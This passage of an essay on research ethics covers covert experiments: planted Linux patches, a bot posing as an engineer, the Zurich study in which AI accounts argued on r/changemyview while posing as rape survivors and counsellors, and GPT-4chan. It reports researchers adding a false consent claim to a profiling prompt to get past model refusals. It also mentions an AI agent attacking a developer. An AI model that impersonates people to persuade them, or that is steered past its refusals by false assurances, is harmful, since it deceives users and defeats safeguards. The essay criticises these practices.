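Kroah-Hartman credits 95 developers with helping with the review, though other counts are as low as just over 80. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that he reverted 37 patches. The corrections reached the main kernel on May 20 and the last of the older supported versions on June 3. The researchers had kept their patches under five lines to save the reviewers' time, but they had not allowed for the time developers would need, once they found out, to decide whether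 they could trust anything else from the same source.

The developers also made mistakes. On April 29, a week after the TAB had accepted that the recent patches were honest, Kroah-Hartman was still posting reverts with a note that commits from the university's addresses had been sent in "bad faith". Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the kernel community owed the university an apology as well. Kees Cook, who had presented the report for the TAB, conceded in an exchange with Machek that the wording was "sub-optimal" and could have separated malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly.

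The TAB advised the university to find an experienced kernel developer who could check patches before submission and stop bad research ideas early. Cook wrote that until then the university's patches would meet "a chilly reception", but the TAB did not demand a permanent ban. It also promised guidance for researchers, which the kernel project later published.

In November 2021, a University of Minnesota professor asked Kroah-Hartman and Cook to let the university send patches again, and they refused. Patches arrived in December anyway, and in January developers noticed that they were incorrect. According to Kroah-Hartman, the university admitted in February 2022 that it had never carried out the promised training. That April, it brought in a kernel developer to help.

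### Could the project's leaders have approved the test?

Wu and Lu had a reasonable case for testing in secret. Bad patches do get into Linux, and an attacker will not announce them. The TAB's review supports their case, since 64 faulty commits from contributors who apparently meant well had still passed review. A warning would have spoiled the test, because reviewers who know that a planted bug is coming will look harder than usual.

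But the researchers could have told the kernel's leaders without warning the reviewers, because the leaders do not review every small driver patch. When Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, they acknowledged that the appropriate way to do such work was to ask community leaders beforehand to approve its goals and methods. Oakes agreed that they should have asked.

In July 2020, the group could have given two or three TAB members a confidential list of the patches and the false names. Those members could then have blocked anything on the list from entering a repository, so the researchers would not have had to rely on spotting each acceptance in time. When Pakki's patches arrived the following April, Kroah-Hartman could have asked whether they were part of an experiment and had an answer that day. The senior kernel developer Al Viro, quoted in The Cyber Post, thought the mess would have been far smaller,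 or might not have happened at all, if the researchers had kept and supplied a list of their submissions.

Even with permission from the kernel's leaders, the maintainer who offered advice and got no answer would have wasted just as much effort, and would still not have consented. Leaders might also refuse a test that could embarrass them, and researchers who respect that answer would have to do without the test. In this case they would not have lost much, because the group would still have had its 138 old patches and could have checked past commits, as the TAB did, without using false names. Wu and Lu also reported that when they raised the danger of malicious contributors, kernel developers replied that they already knew about it, so three patches could add little.

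### Repairnator and its invented engineer

Two years before the Minnesota study, a research team led by the computer scientist Martin Monperrus also sent patches to open-source developers under a false name, but these patches were meant to work. The team's bot, Repairnator, monitored software projects for code that had just failed its automated tests, reproduced the failure, and ran several repair programs to look for a change that made the tests pass. In 2018 the team submitted the resulting patches as the work of Luc Esape, supposedly a software engineer in their lab, with a profile picture and a GitHub account. Developers accepted five of the patches in the first half of that year.

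Monperrus and colleagues explained the disguise in *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018). They wanted to show that a bot could compete with human programmers, which meant finding a fix before the developers did and getting them to accept it. They believed that people are biased against machines and forgive more errors in a human colleague, so a bot under its own name would not have been judged fairly. Afterwards they disclosed on each of Luc's proposals that Luc was a bot, so the developers who had dealt with it could see.

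This deception was much gentler than the one in Minnesota, since the projects got working fixes and a proper debriefing. But the false name still caused trouble. One project accepted code only from contributors who had signed a legal agreement, and a bot cannot sign one. Kroah-Hartman had a similar objection to the Minnesota study. Its researchers had used invented names to agree to the kernel's Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A project that later finds stolen code needs a real person to answer for it.

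The argument about bias has some force, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in 2026 also complained of prejudice. But developers who treat a bot's patch differently from a person's evidently think its origin matters, and the disguise took that decision away from them. Monperrus's team could have avoided the bias without inventing a person by inviting projects to join a blind comparison, with no names on any of the patches. Developers also have a practical reason to care who sent a patch. Kroah-Hartman said that kernel developers don't trust a contributor to be right every time, but trust that "you will be there to fix it when you get it wrong". Luc Esape could not have done that unless someone on the team had answered in his name.

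## AI accounts posing as people on forums

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team that gave its affiliation as the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with people on Reddit from 34 accounts. On some of them, the AI claimed to be an abuse survivor or a trauma counsellor. The team wanted to know how well AI persuades people who don't realise they are talking to an AI.

The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit (a Reddit community with its own moderators and rules) with almost four million members. Users post an opinion there and ask others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion, and a poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta", which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of success. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content, and the researchers decided to break them.

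### How the accounts produced a comment

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they wrote while the experiment was still running. An AI model first discarded any post that required knowledge of events after 2023, because some of the models they used had learned nothing later. The researchers then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty:

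- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalization:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model.
- **Community aligned:** the reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

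A model read each poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess that person's traits. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions. The researchers told the model to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of a first job. They also told it that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had done so. The researchers presumably added this false claim to get around a safeguard, since AI models sometimes refuse to profile strangers.

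A member of the team read every comment to make sure nothing harmful was posted. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes some of the comments that passed this review. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, targeted at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. An ethics committee might not have foreseen these identities, but the researchers could see them in the finished comments. They seem to have checked whether each comment took a harmful position, but not whether lying about having been raped was harmful.

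### The success rates

The draft gives these results:

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They ranked the personalized comments in the 99th percentile among the forum's regular users and the 98th among experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas.

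Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. The personalized replies did about one percentage point better than the generic ones, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

The comparison with humans has several weaknesses. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478. Posts by people who lost interest, and so awarded no deltas, were probably more likely to disappear, because the forum expects posters to answer their challengers within three hours. It is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. If it doesn't, the gap is partly an artefact. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. That is still well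 above 3%, but it is about half the average rate in the researchers' reduced sample. It may also be too low, since the total could include comments that Reddit had hidden from other users.

The baseline also includes every direct human reply, even one-line replies and those posted after the original poster had left the discussion. The researchers report that their result holds after adjusting for the timing of replies. But each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, far more than most people write for a Reddit comment.

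People can award a delta without abandoning a belief. In a human discussion that the draft uses as an example, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers in shortage subjects gave a delta and thanked the commenter for raising factors they had ignored. That person may well have still wanted higher pay for physics teachers. Posters on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, and the researchers did not check a week later whether anyone still held the new view. The results are weak evidence of how AI would affect someone who came across political propaganda without asking for it.

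The models behind the accounts could also lie, inventing whatever biography suited the argument, while an honest person arguing about sexual violence or policing can draw only on their own life. If the account posing as a survivor changed anyone's mind, the false testimony may have persuaded them more than the quality of the reasoning did. The researchers did not report separate success rates for comments with and without an invented background, so nobody can tell how much the lies contributed.

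### What the comments contained

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive's 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts and 1,515 discussion threads. The experiment's accounts reportedly posted 1,783 comments, 251 more than the archive contains. The missing comments had probably disappeared before anyone compiled the archive, for instance because Reddit or the moderators had removed them, though nobody seems to have accounted for them individually. Only one of the 34 accounts is absent, so missing accounts can explain little of the gap. The draft's figure of 1,061 is lower still because it counts posts, not comments, and the researchers wrote the draft before they had finished the experiment.

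Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the comments. It found that 67.2% referred to the other person's identity, claimed an identity for the account, or did both. The model labeled 46.1% as referring to the other person's identity, but the published examples include comments that merely mention teenagers, American tourists or Eastern religions, which may have been the subject of the discussion. The 67.2% figure is therefore not a measure of how many comments exploited something personal about the reader.

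The accounts claimed an identity of their own in 42.9% of comments, or 657 times. This is the more serious finding, because an AI model has no race, job or past. Only 3.9% of comments cited formal credentials, while 64.7% appealed to personal experience. Those appeals may have been effective because asking a stranger to prove that something painful happened to them is ruder than asking for a source.

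Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 93.3% of comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, though the forum requires direct replies to do that. They argue that the accounts appealed to authority far more often than human commenters do. They took the human rate from earlier studies of the same forum, and they acknowledge that the two groups still need to be compared within the same threads. They checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. The archive doesn't show which condition produced each comment, so it can't be used to test whether the models lied more when they had a profile of the reader.

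### A review that could only advise

In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political debate to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The project contained four studies, and only the Reddit study used bots. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

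The university said the committee's advice was not legally binding. It also told The Atlantic that the committee cannot reject a study (*"The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen"*, 2025). An American institutional review board (IRB) can refuse to approve one.

The experiment as designed could not have complied with the platform's rules, because the subreddit bans undisclosed AI and Reddit bans misleading impersonation. The Zurich committee did not have to approve or reject the study, so it could point out this conflict and leave the researchers to resolve it. The researchers ignored its advice, yet they gave the moderators an approval number and said in their public defence that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical.

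The study also changed after the review. The moderators' announcement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), states that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. If so, the committee never considered the profiling. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision that lets a team submit a group of studies before settling the details of each. The moderators thought this invited abuse, and their concern seems justified, at least for studies in which those details determine whether a bot cites a statistic or describes a rape.

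It then became harder to establish who was responsible for the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's claim that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. The university said that none of its researchers or students were involved while the experiment ran, and that the team was responsible. But the team had told the moderators that the university had approved the study. A committee that cannot stop studies by the university's own researchers has even less influence over a researcher who has left.

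### Disclosure, warning and bans

The moderators learned of the experiment on March 17, 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after collecting their data. The experiment was therefore over before any backlash could begin, although Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract describes it as halted after one. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the hostility. The researchers wanted to debrief the forum's members, but refused when the moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish.

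The moderators complained to the university. They asked for a public apology, a review of how the study had been approved, and a requirement that any future study that interacts with users get moderators' permission. The chair of the ethics committee replied that there had been a careful investigation and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The chair also said the committee would coordinate with communities before such experiments in future. The committee could not legally prevent publication, and it thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because, in its view, the project had produced important insights and the risks, including trauma, were minimal.

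On April 26, the moderators told members about the experiment, 40 days after learning of it themselves. They said they had waited to give the university time to respond. They listed the 13 accounts that were still active and locked the comments, but left them up so that people could see what they had been replying to. Anyone who had confided in an account posing as a survivor the previous November learned the truth about five months later, from a general announcement, if they still read the forum.

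Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had not known about the study, had banned all the accounts, and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

Reddit had, however, noticed many of the accounts. In *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho reports that the researchers said 21 of their 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, so the accounts could still post but other members could not see the posts. This fits Reddit's statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. The shadow bans also weaken a claim in the researchers' draft, which took the absence of complaints from users as a sign that AI accounts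 could blend into a community, because Reddit's own filters caught most of the accounts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit, if it could detect the accounts, waited for the moderators to complain before banning them, which is a fair question about the 13 that kept posting for months.

Within days of the announcement, the researchers said they would not publish, apologised to the forum, and permanently ended their use of the data. They did not reveal their names. One of them wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a scholar at the same university who studies AI persuasion, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats and feared for their families. The Minnesota researchers had apologised under their own names, but they had less choice because their names were on the paper.

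When Swissinfo reported on the case in 2025, the university was still investigating and had yet to resolve Reddit's legal demands, which were unspecified. Zurich's data protection commissioner had concerns about the profiling but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have made public how the inquiry or the legal demands ended. The known sanctions are a warning to someone who, according to the university, had already left, and a ban on accounts that were no longer needed. The only consequence that seriously affected the researchers was the loss of the paper, which they officially chose not to publish.

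### Did the experiment have to be secret?

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent without undermining the study. In earlier experiments on AI persuasion, participants had usually signed up for money and knew they were being studied. People who expect persuasion may resist it, or may be more agreeable than usual. A propagandist's targets get no warning, so a study with consent can't show how they would react. The researchers added that they had approached only people who had asked for counterarguments, and that their 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000 comments daily.

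The volume of comments is a weak defence, because each one went to a particular person who had reason to read it carefully. The argument about realism is stronger. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* also mentions this work, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI had its models write replies to existing posts and asked testers to compare their persuasiveness with that of human replies. The original posters never saw the models' replies, which protected them, but a tester rating an argument about teachers' pay may never have had a view on the subject. OpenAI's method can compare the quality of arguments but can't show whether they change the mind of someone who disagrees.

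Other studies have measured persuasion with participants' consent. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested arguments at least as risky as those on Reddit. Participants gave informed consent, were warned that the information might be inaccurate, and knew they were talking to an AI. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving. An earlier study described in The Atlantic tried to argue believers out of conspiracy theories, and about a quarter of them lost faith in theirs. The journal *Science* has since flagged that paper over problems with the analysis, but a reanalysis gives results of similar size, according to the notice as reported in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The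 Atlantic that the Zurich finding, that AI can be more persuasive than most humans, matches laboratory results.

The study needed to be covert only to show how people respond when they have no idea that AI is involved. Even for this, the researchers could have sought partial consent, as in the gardening example, by asking members to sign up for six months in which some replies might come from AI, without saying which. Participants would have been somewhat more suspicious than usual, but this would probably have faded after a few weeks of ordinary arguments. A commenter under Retraction Watch's report similarly suggested setting up a new subreddit with rules that allowed such experiments. The commenter expected that too few people would join, and thought this proved the point, because the researchers had needed a lively forum that volunteers had spent years building.

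The moderators said they would have refused this experiment, but they were open to other research. One of them told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give data and help to researchers who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. The Zurich team could have asked for a version of the experiment that the moderators would accept. Expecting a refusal was a poor reason not to ask, and it suggests that the researchers understood what the community wanted.

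### Should the results have been published?

The committee's view that suppressing the paper was disproportionate has some merit. Withholding it could not undo the deception. If the results could help platforms defend themselves against propaganda, the people who had been deceived might at least get some benefit from them.

The CMV Mod Team was more concerned about future experiments. It argued that because most academics want to publish, a journal article would reward the researchers for breaking the rules and encourage others to do the same. Wu and Lu had withdrawn the Linux paper partly to avoid setting such an example. The moderators also thought the committee had weighed the wrong harm. It had considered whether individuals might suffer trauma, but the moderators were worried that forum members could no longer assume they were arguing with people.

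The moderators have the stronger case, mainly because the lost results were less valuable than the committee assumed. Laboratory studies had already reached the draft's general conclusion, and the study's design could not establish the more striking claim that AI is up to six times as persuasive as people. But that claim is still circulating, because Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft when the researchers withdrew access to it. Because of the decision not to publish, the full paper that might have let others check the claim will probably never appear. An independent group could have examined the data and published a short assessment without crediting the researchers.

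### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released bots on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, which is notorious for racism and antisemitism. The Zurich researchers had ignored their committee, but Kilcher had no committee overseeing him, and users had no university to complain to. The bots ran GPT-4chan, a model he made by further training GPT-J, a freely available language model, on more than three years of posts from the board. They wrote roughly 30,000 posts over a few days. Some users became suspicious because one apparent person was posting at all hours, and they argued about whether it was a bot, a government agent or a team. Kilcher explained what he had done in a video afterwards.

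Kilcher treated the project largely as a prank. The medical AI researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner objected that it was an experiment on people that no ethics board would have allowed, since he had exposed users, possibly including teenagers, to a stream of automated abuse without asking them. Regular readers had chosen a board full of abuse, so the added harm to them was smaller than it would be on r/changemyview, but they hadn't consented to the experiment, and the bots added to the hate speech everyone else has to deal with.

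Kilcher had also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could download it and run similar bots. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked downloads, but people had already copied the model. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a letter condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers signed it. The letter had no formal force. Kilcher had no grant to lose and no paper under review, and he had not needed anyone's approval to begin.

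## What people object to when they are studied without consent

People who learn they were experimented on tend to make several complaints at once. Jaidka and Ahmed list four about the Reddit experiment: the lack of consent, the broken forum rules, the impersonation, and the tailoring of arguments to individuals without permission. Linux maintainers complained about wasted work as well as deception. Others object to the risk, or to having had no way to opt out.

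These complaints call for different remedies. Researchers can waste less of people's time by asking for less of it, but to avoid lying to them they may need a different study. Comparing cases helps separate the complaints. If people are just as angry in a case that lacks one feature, that feature probably isn't the main reason for their anger.

### Asking permission in chatrooms

Some people may not want to be studied. Hudson and Bruckman (2004), in *Go Away*, tested this in March 2003 by entering chatrooms on the ICQ network under the nickname "Chat Study". In some rooms they said nothing. In a second group they announced that they were researchers recording the room for a study of language use. In a third they added that anyone could opt out by private message, and in a fourth they asked people to opt in. They stayed about six minutes and noted whether a moderator threw them out. Their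 analysis covers the 137 rooms that had a moderator and an active conversation.

| Announcement | Rooms | Rooms that removed the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 29% |
| Recording | 34 | 56% |
| Recording, with a way to opt out | 36 | 72% |
| Request to opt in | 39 | 62% |

The three announcements did not differ significantly, so offering people a choice did not make the researchers any more welcome. Only four of the 766 people who could opt in did so, and only two of the 443 who could opt out. An opt-in rule would therefore have excluded more than 99% of people from the study, while an opt-out rule would have included more than 99%. The two groups were presumably much alike, so people's failure to respond is very little evidence of what they want.

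It is also unclear what the moderators disliked. Of the 77 removals, 13 came with a message calling the announcement spam or advertising, and 10 with an explicit refusal to be studied, such as "we dont do studies". Hudson and Bruckman acknowledged that they could not separate hostility to research from hostility to the request for consent. Posting an equally long announcement about something else in another set of rooms would have helped show what the moderators objected to. The silent visits are also an imperfect comparison, since the nickname may have revealed that the visitors were researchers.

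Chat rooms with five people were about twice as likely to remove researchers as those with 18. People in a small chat room may think of their conversation as private even if anyone can join.

The study itself experimented on about 2,260 people without their consent, and its stated purpose was false. Georgia Tech's ethics board granted a waiver. Before leaving each room, the researchers told people what they had really been studying. They did not return to debrief the rooms that had thrown them out, reasoning that those people wanted to be left alone. They concluded that getting consent in chatrooms is impracticable. That seems right for strangers who interrupt a live conversation, but it has little bearing on researchers who write to a community's moderators weeks in advance.

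### What Twitter users said they minded

In July 2016, two researchers asked 268 people with public Twitter accounts how they felt about scientists using their tweets. Most (61%) had not known that scientists did this, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do it without permission. Yet only 21% were uncomfortable with tweets being used in research. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would agree and 14% would refuse, while the rest said it would depend.

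Many people, then, want to be asked for consent even when they would probably give it. The bioethicist Samia Hurst gave a plausible reason in her interview with Horizons, where she described taking part in a study as providing a service. People may resent having a service taken from them without being asked, even if they would have gladly provided it.

The survey also asked how people would feel about a study of their tweets under particular conditions.

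| Condition | Very or somewhat uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Nobody told them | 67% |
| The researchers told them afterwards | 50% |
| They had deleted the tweet | 64% |
| The researchers also analysed their public profile | 55% |
| The researchers had no further profile information | 20% |
| The tweet was one of a few dozen | 47% |
| The tweet was one of millions | 21% |

Profiling made a large difference, even though the profiles were public. Debriefing helped, but half of the respondents would still have been uncomfortable. The questions were hypothetical and concerned researchers who only read tweets. The respondents were people who do small online tasks for pay, including surveys, so they may be more tolerant of research than most. Another 100 respondents, whose main accounts were closed to the public, were less favourable throughout.

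### Emails that looked like legal threats

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handle two privacy laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Both let people ask a business what data it holds about them. According to Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021), a program looked for each site's contact address, estimated how likely it was to be right, and chose a type of email based on that estimate. Some sites got an email that described the study. Sites with the highest estimates could get several emails from invented people instead.

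The emails that disclosed the research were not threatening. Princeton University (2021) sent one on December 14 that began by identifying the senders as researchers and asked a few brief questions. The emails sent under invented names also asked about privacy practices, but at least one ended by citing the California Civil Code and demanding a reply within 45 days.

That email went to the owner of a hobby website, who described the experience in *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*. The owner thought it looked like something a professional litigant would send before deciding whether to sue, and dreaded having to defend a personal project in court. A week later a friend explained that it came from a study. According to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, Jeff Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, said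 that even he would have had to do some research to answer, and that many businesses would need to pay outside lawyers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021) reported anecdotal evidence that several recipients had consulted lawyers, and added that many of the recipients seemed to be small organisations with little or no money.

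Princeton's IRB had decided that the study was not research on human subjects, because it was about websites' policies. An open-source developer, rysiek (2021), objected in *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* that people run those websites, often without pay. The researchers also said they knew of no adverse consequences for a site that ignored the emails. That was probably true, since nobody was going to sue, but the recipients could not have known that. The harm came from what the emails led them to believe, so a review of the study's risks had to start from how a worried recipient would read them.

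Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, stopped the emails on December 15 and apologised three days later. He still planned to publish the results then. On December 21 he announced that the team would delete all the responses and was telling recipients to disregard the emails. The hobbyist doubted that the data were very useful, because some sites had probably written a privacy policy only after the email arrived.

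This case comes fairly close to isolating deception. Both kinds of email arrived uninvited and took time to answer, but people complained mostly about the invented senders and the legal language. The hobbyist supported the privacy law and thought a university should study compliance with it. Honest requests can annoy people too. *Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022) sent survey invitations to developers at addresses found in public code changes, and received a small number of complaints from people who had not realised their addresses were visible. Their reaction was much milder, and it was about how the addresses had been found.

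A later study of the same Californian law, *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), used real people instead of invented ones. California residents who wanted to know what companies held about them made requests by whatever method each company prescribed, then shared the results. The researchers spent more than a year working out how to do this ethically, and took care to avoid legal questions and anything that would read as a threat. Their IRB had also declined to review the study as human subjects research, so they got no more formal oversight than the Princeton team. They admitted that the requests might cost companies money, but the requests came from people who had a right to make them.

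Mishcon de Reya also worried that if website owners learn to ignore emails that might be part of a study, they may ignore genuine requests as well. The Linux developers' new suspicion of small patches from strangers was a similar harm, and in both cases it affected people who had nothing to do with the research.

### Experiments that communities accepted

Researchers have also run field experiments with a community's permission but without asking each member. In 2016, J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum with about 13.5 million subscribers, to test whether displaying the rules would improve newcomers' behaviour or put them off commenting. In the month before the experiment, moderators removed about 52% of newcomers' comments.

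*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment in which software pinned a comment with the rules to the top of some new discussions and not others. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Displaying the rules increased newcomers' comments by 70% on average and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by 8 percentage points.

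Displaying the rules may not have reduced the moderators' work. Suppose that without the rules displayed, a group of discussions would have drawn 100 newcomer comments and moderators would have removed 52. With the rules displayed, the same discussions might draw 170, and at a removal rate of 44% moderators would remove about 75. The study also doesn't show whether the rules changed how people behaved or who chose to comment.

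The commenters did not give individual consent. The moderators and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics board reviewed the study beforehand, and Matias debriefed the community afterwards. The study's software, CivilServant, became a general tool. Matias and Mou's *CivilServant* (2018) presents it as a way for communities to test their own policies and repeat one another's experiments. Moderators decide how much access to give its bot. According to Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025), communities and researchers have used the software almost continuously for nearly a decade.

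An experiment run with permission can still be risky. On r/worldnews, Matias tested pinned comments that encouraged people to fact-check news from unreliable sources. Reddit ranked posts partly by how much discussion they attracted, so the extra comments might have spread the stories people were checking, as Nieman Lab (2017) reported. The researchers foresaw this risk and included the posts' ranking in their measurements.

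*Thread With Caution* (2022) describes a study of a tool that helps people notice when a discussion is becoming tense. The study took place on r/changemyview, the forum that the Zurich team later deceived. The researchers discussed it with the moderators, who passed on members' questions and added the answers to a pinned post. The forum welcomed this study but condemned the Zurich team's. The earlier study was also gentler and did not involve invented rape survivors, so the difference in reaction can't be attributed to permission alone. But moderators are more likely to approve gentle studies, which is a good reason to ask them.

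### What permission cost the science

Researchers have run large studies with moderators' cooperation. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with 97,616 participants on a Reddit feature that guides people as they write a post. Communities enrolled themselves or accepted an invitation from Reddit employees. In an experiment on r/science, cooperation also improved the design in a way that an outsider working in secret could not have arranged. The moderators changed their forum's code to hide which discussions displayed the rules, so that knowing this could not influence what they removed.

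Asking permission biases which communities are studied. Moderators who volunteer for an experiment probably run better-organised forums than those who ignore the invitation, so a rule that works on r/science may fail elsewhere. Communities also have to do some of the work. Before Wikipedia communities joined the experiment in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023), they had to reach consensus in a public discussion, translate the new features and make sure help pages existed.

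The largest cost is that some questions become hard to ask. No moderator is likely to approve a test of whether false testimony about sexual violence wins arguments. Researchers have found partial substitutes for covert experiments on persuasion:

- For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants gave informed consent after learning that they might encounter persuasive information. The result in the title is less alarming than the Zurich team's, though the warning may have put some people on their guard.
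- *Outer Limits* (2026) presents a browser extension that replaces posts and comments on Reddit only on the participant's own screen. It stops the participant's votes and replies from reaching Reddit, so no bystander sees them. The drawback is that no real community can answer.
- For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, researchers created six new subreddits and recruited members through advertisements. Members talked to one another for four weeks.

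The last of these is a partial answer to the commenter's prediction that too few people would join a subreddit built for experiments, since researchers can recruit people by advertising.

### Whether the loudest members speak for the rest

Defenders of covert research can reply that outrage is a poor measure of harm, since a few angry people may write most of the complaints. This argument has some merit. In the chatrooms, a single moderator could remove the researchers on behalf of everyone, so the removal rates don't show what share of people objected. Respondents to the Twitter survey were more willing to help than the scandals would suggest, and tests of attitudes to product experiments also found the public divided.

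A later experiment in a feminist discussion community on Reddit provides a more direct check. Researchers designed it with community representatives over several months, then sent debriefing messages to participants in 2020. The messages reached 1,177 accounts. Ten people logged in to see what data the researchers had collected, and three of them opted out. In the Twitter survey, by contrast, 29% had said they would opt out of all academic research if they could.

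This low number doesn't show that the other 1,167 approved. Some probably never opened the message, and the chatroom figures show that silence can be misleading. People who never learn of an experiment can't complain about it. Hudson and Bruckman pointed out that the argument that these people haven't been harmed depends on the secret never coming out. To learn how most participants feel, researchers could ask a random sample of them after the debriefing, instead of relying on the angriest comments or on a lack of comments.

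The worry about loud members applies to moderators too. Several of the 22 people who replied to the debriefing messages in the feminist community had been banned by its moderators, and they complained about the moderators. The problem is sharper in *AppealMod* (2023), which tested a system on the Reddit forum r/pics that made some banned users fill in a form before moderators could see their appeals. The researchers treated the moderators' agreement as "proxy consent" for the users, reasoning that moderators represent the community. But the system was meant to save the moderators work, and the users were in a dispute with them. In a case like this someone else should speak for the users, perhaps a former moderator or a panel of ordinary members. *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science* (2015) had already proposed weighing risks and benefits for several parties, which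 is better than treating a community as one person.

### Which complaints hold up

The lack of individual consent can't explain the anger by itself. The r/science experiment lacked it too, like the Facebook, Linux and Zurich experiments, yet communities kept using the same software for years. The Twitter survey shows that people do care about being asked, but they seem to tolerate an experiment if it is mild, nobody lies to them, and someone they recognise as responsible for the community has approved it.

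The evidence most strongly supports the objection to deception about who is writing or what is at stake. Such deception caused real fear in the Princeton study, although an honest version of the email existed, and it was central to the complaints in the Linux and Zurich cases. Facebook invented no false identities and still faced an outcry, so deception isn't the only thing that angers people. The complaint about ignored rules is also well supported, since r/changemyview had shown that it would work with researchers who asked. Deception and ignoring the rules often go together, because researchers who ask the moderators for permission have to tell them the truth.

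Lost time is a serious complaint when people have to work to deal with a message, such as a patch or a legal query, but a pinned comment takes only a few seconds to read. Profiling clearly makes people uncomfortable, though the best evidence for this comes from hypothetical questions. How serious the complaint about risk is depends on the study, and the Princeton emails show that researchers can easily underestimate the risk if they consider only what they intend to do.

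Very few people opt out when they can, but an opt-out can be easy to provide. Wikipedia's newcomers did not know they were in an experiment, but they could turn the new features on or off in their settings. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used accounts to give awards to Reddit users without their consent. The researchers planned a single public post instead of messaging those users afterwards, because they thought the users were unlikely to remember the award. They may have been right about that, but researchers in the feminist community's experiment had already messaged more than a thousand Reddit users individually, and three of those users wanted their data removed.

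## The research rules written afterwards, and whether they were followed

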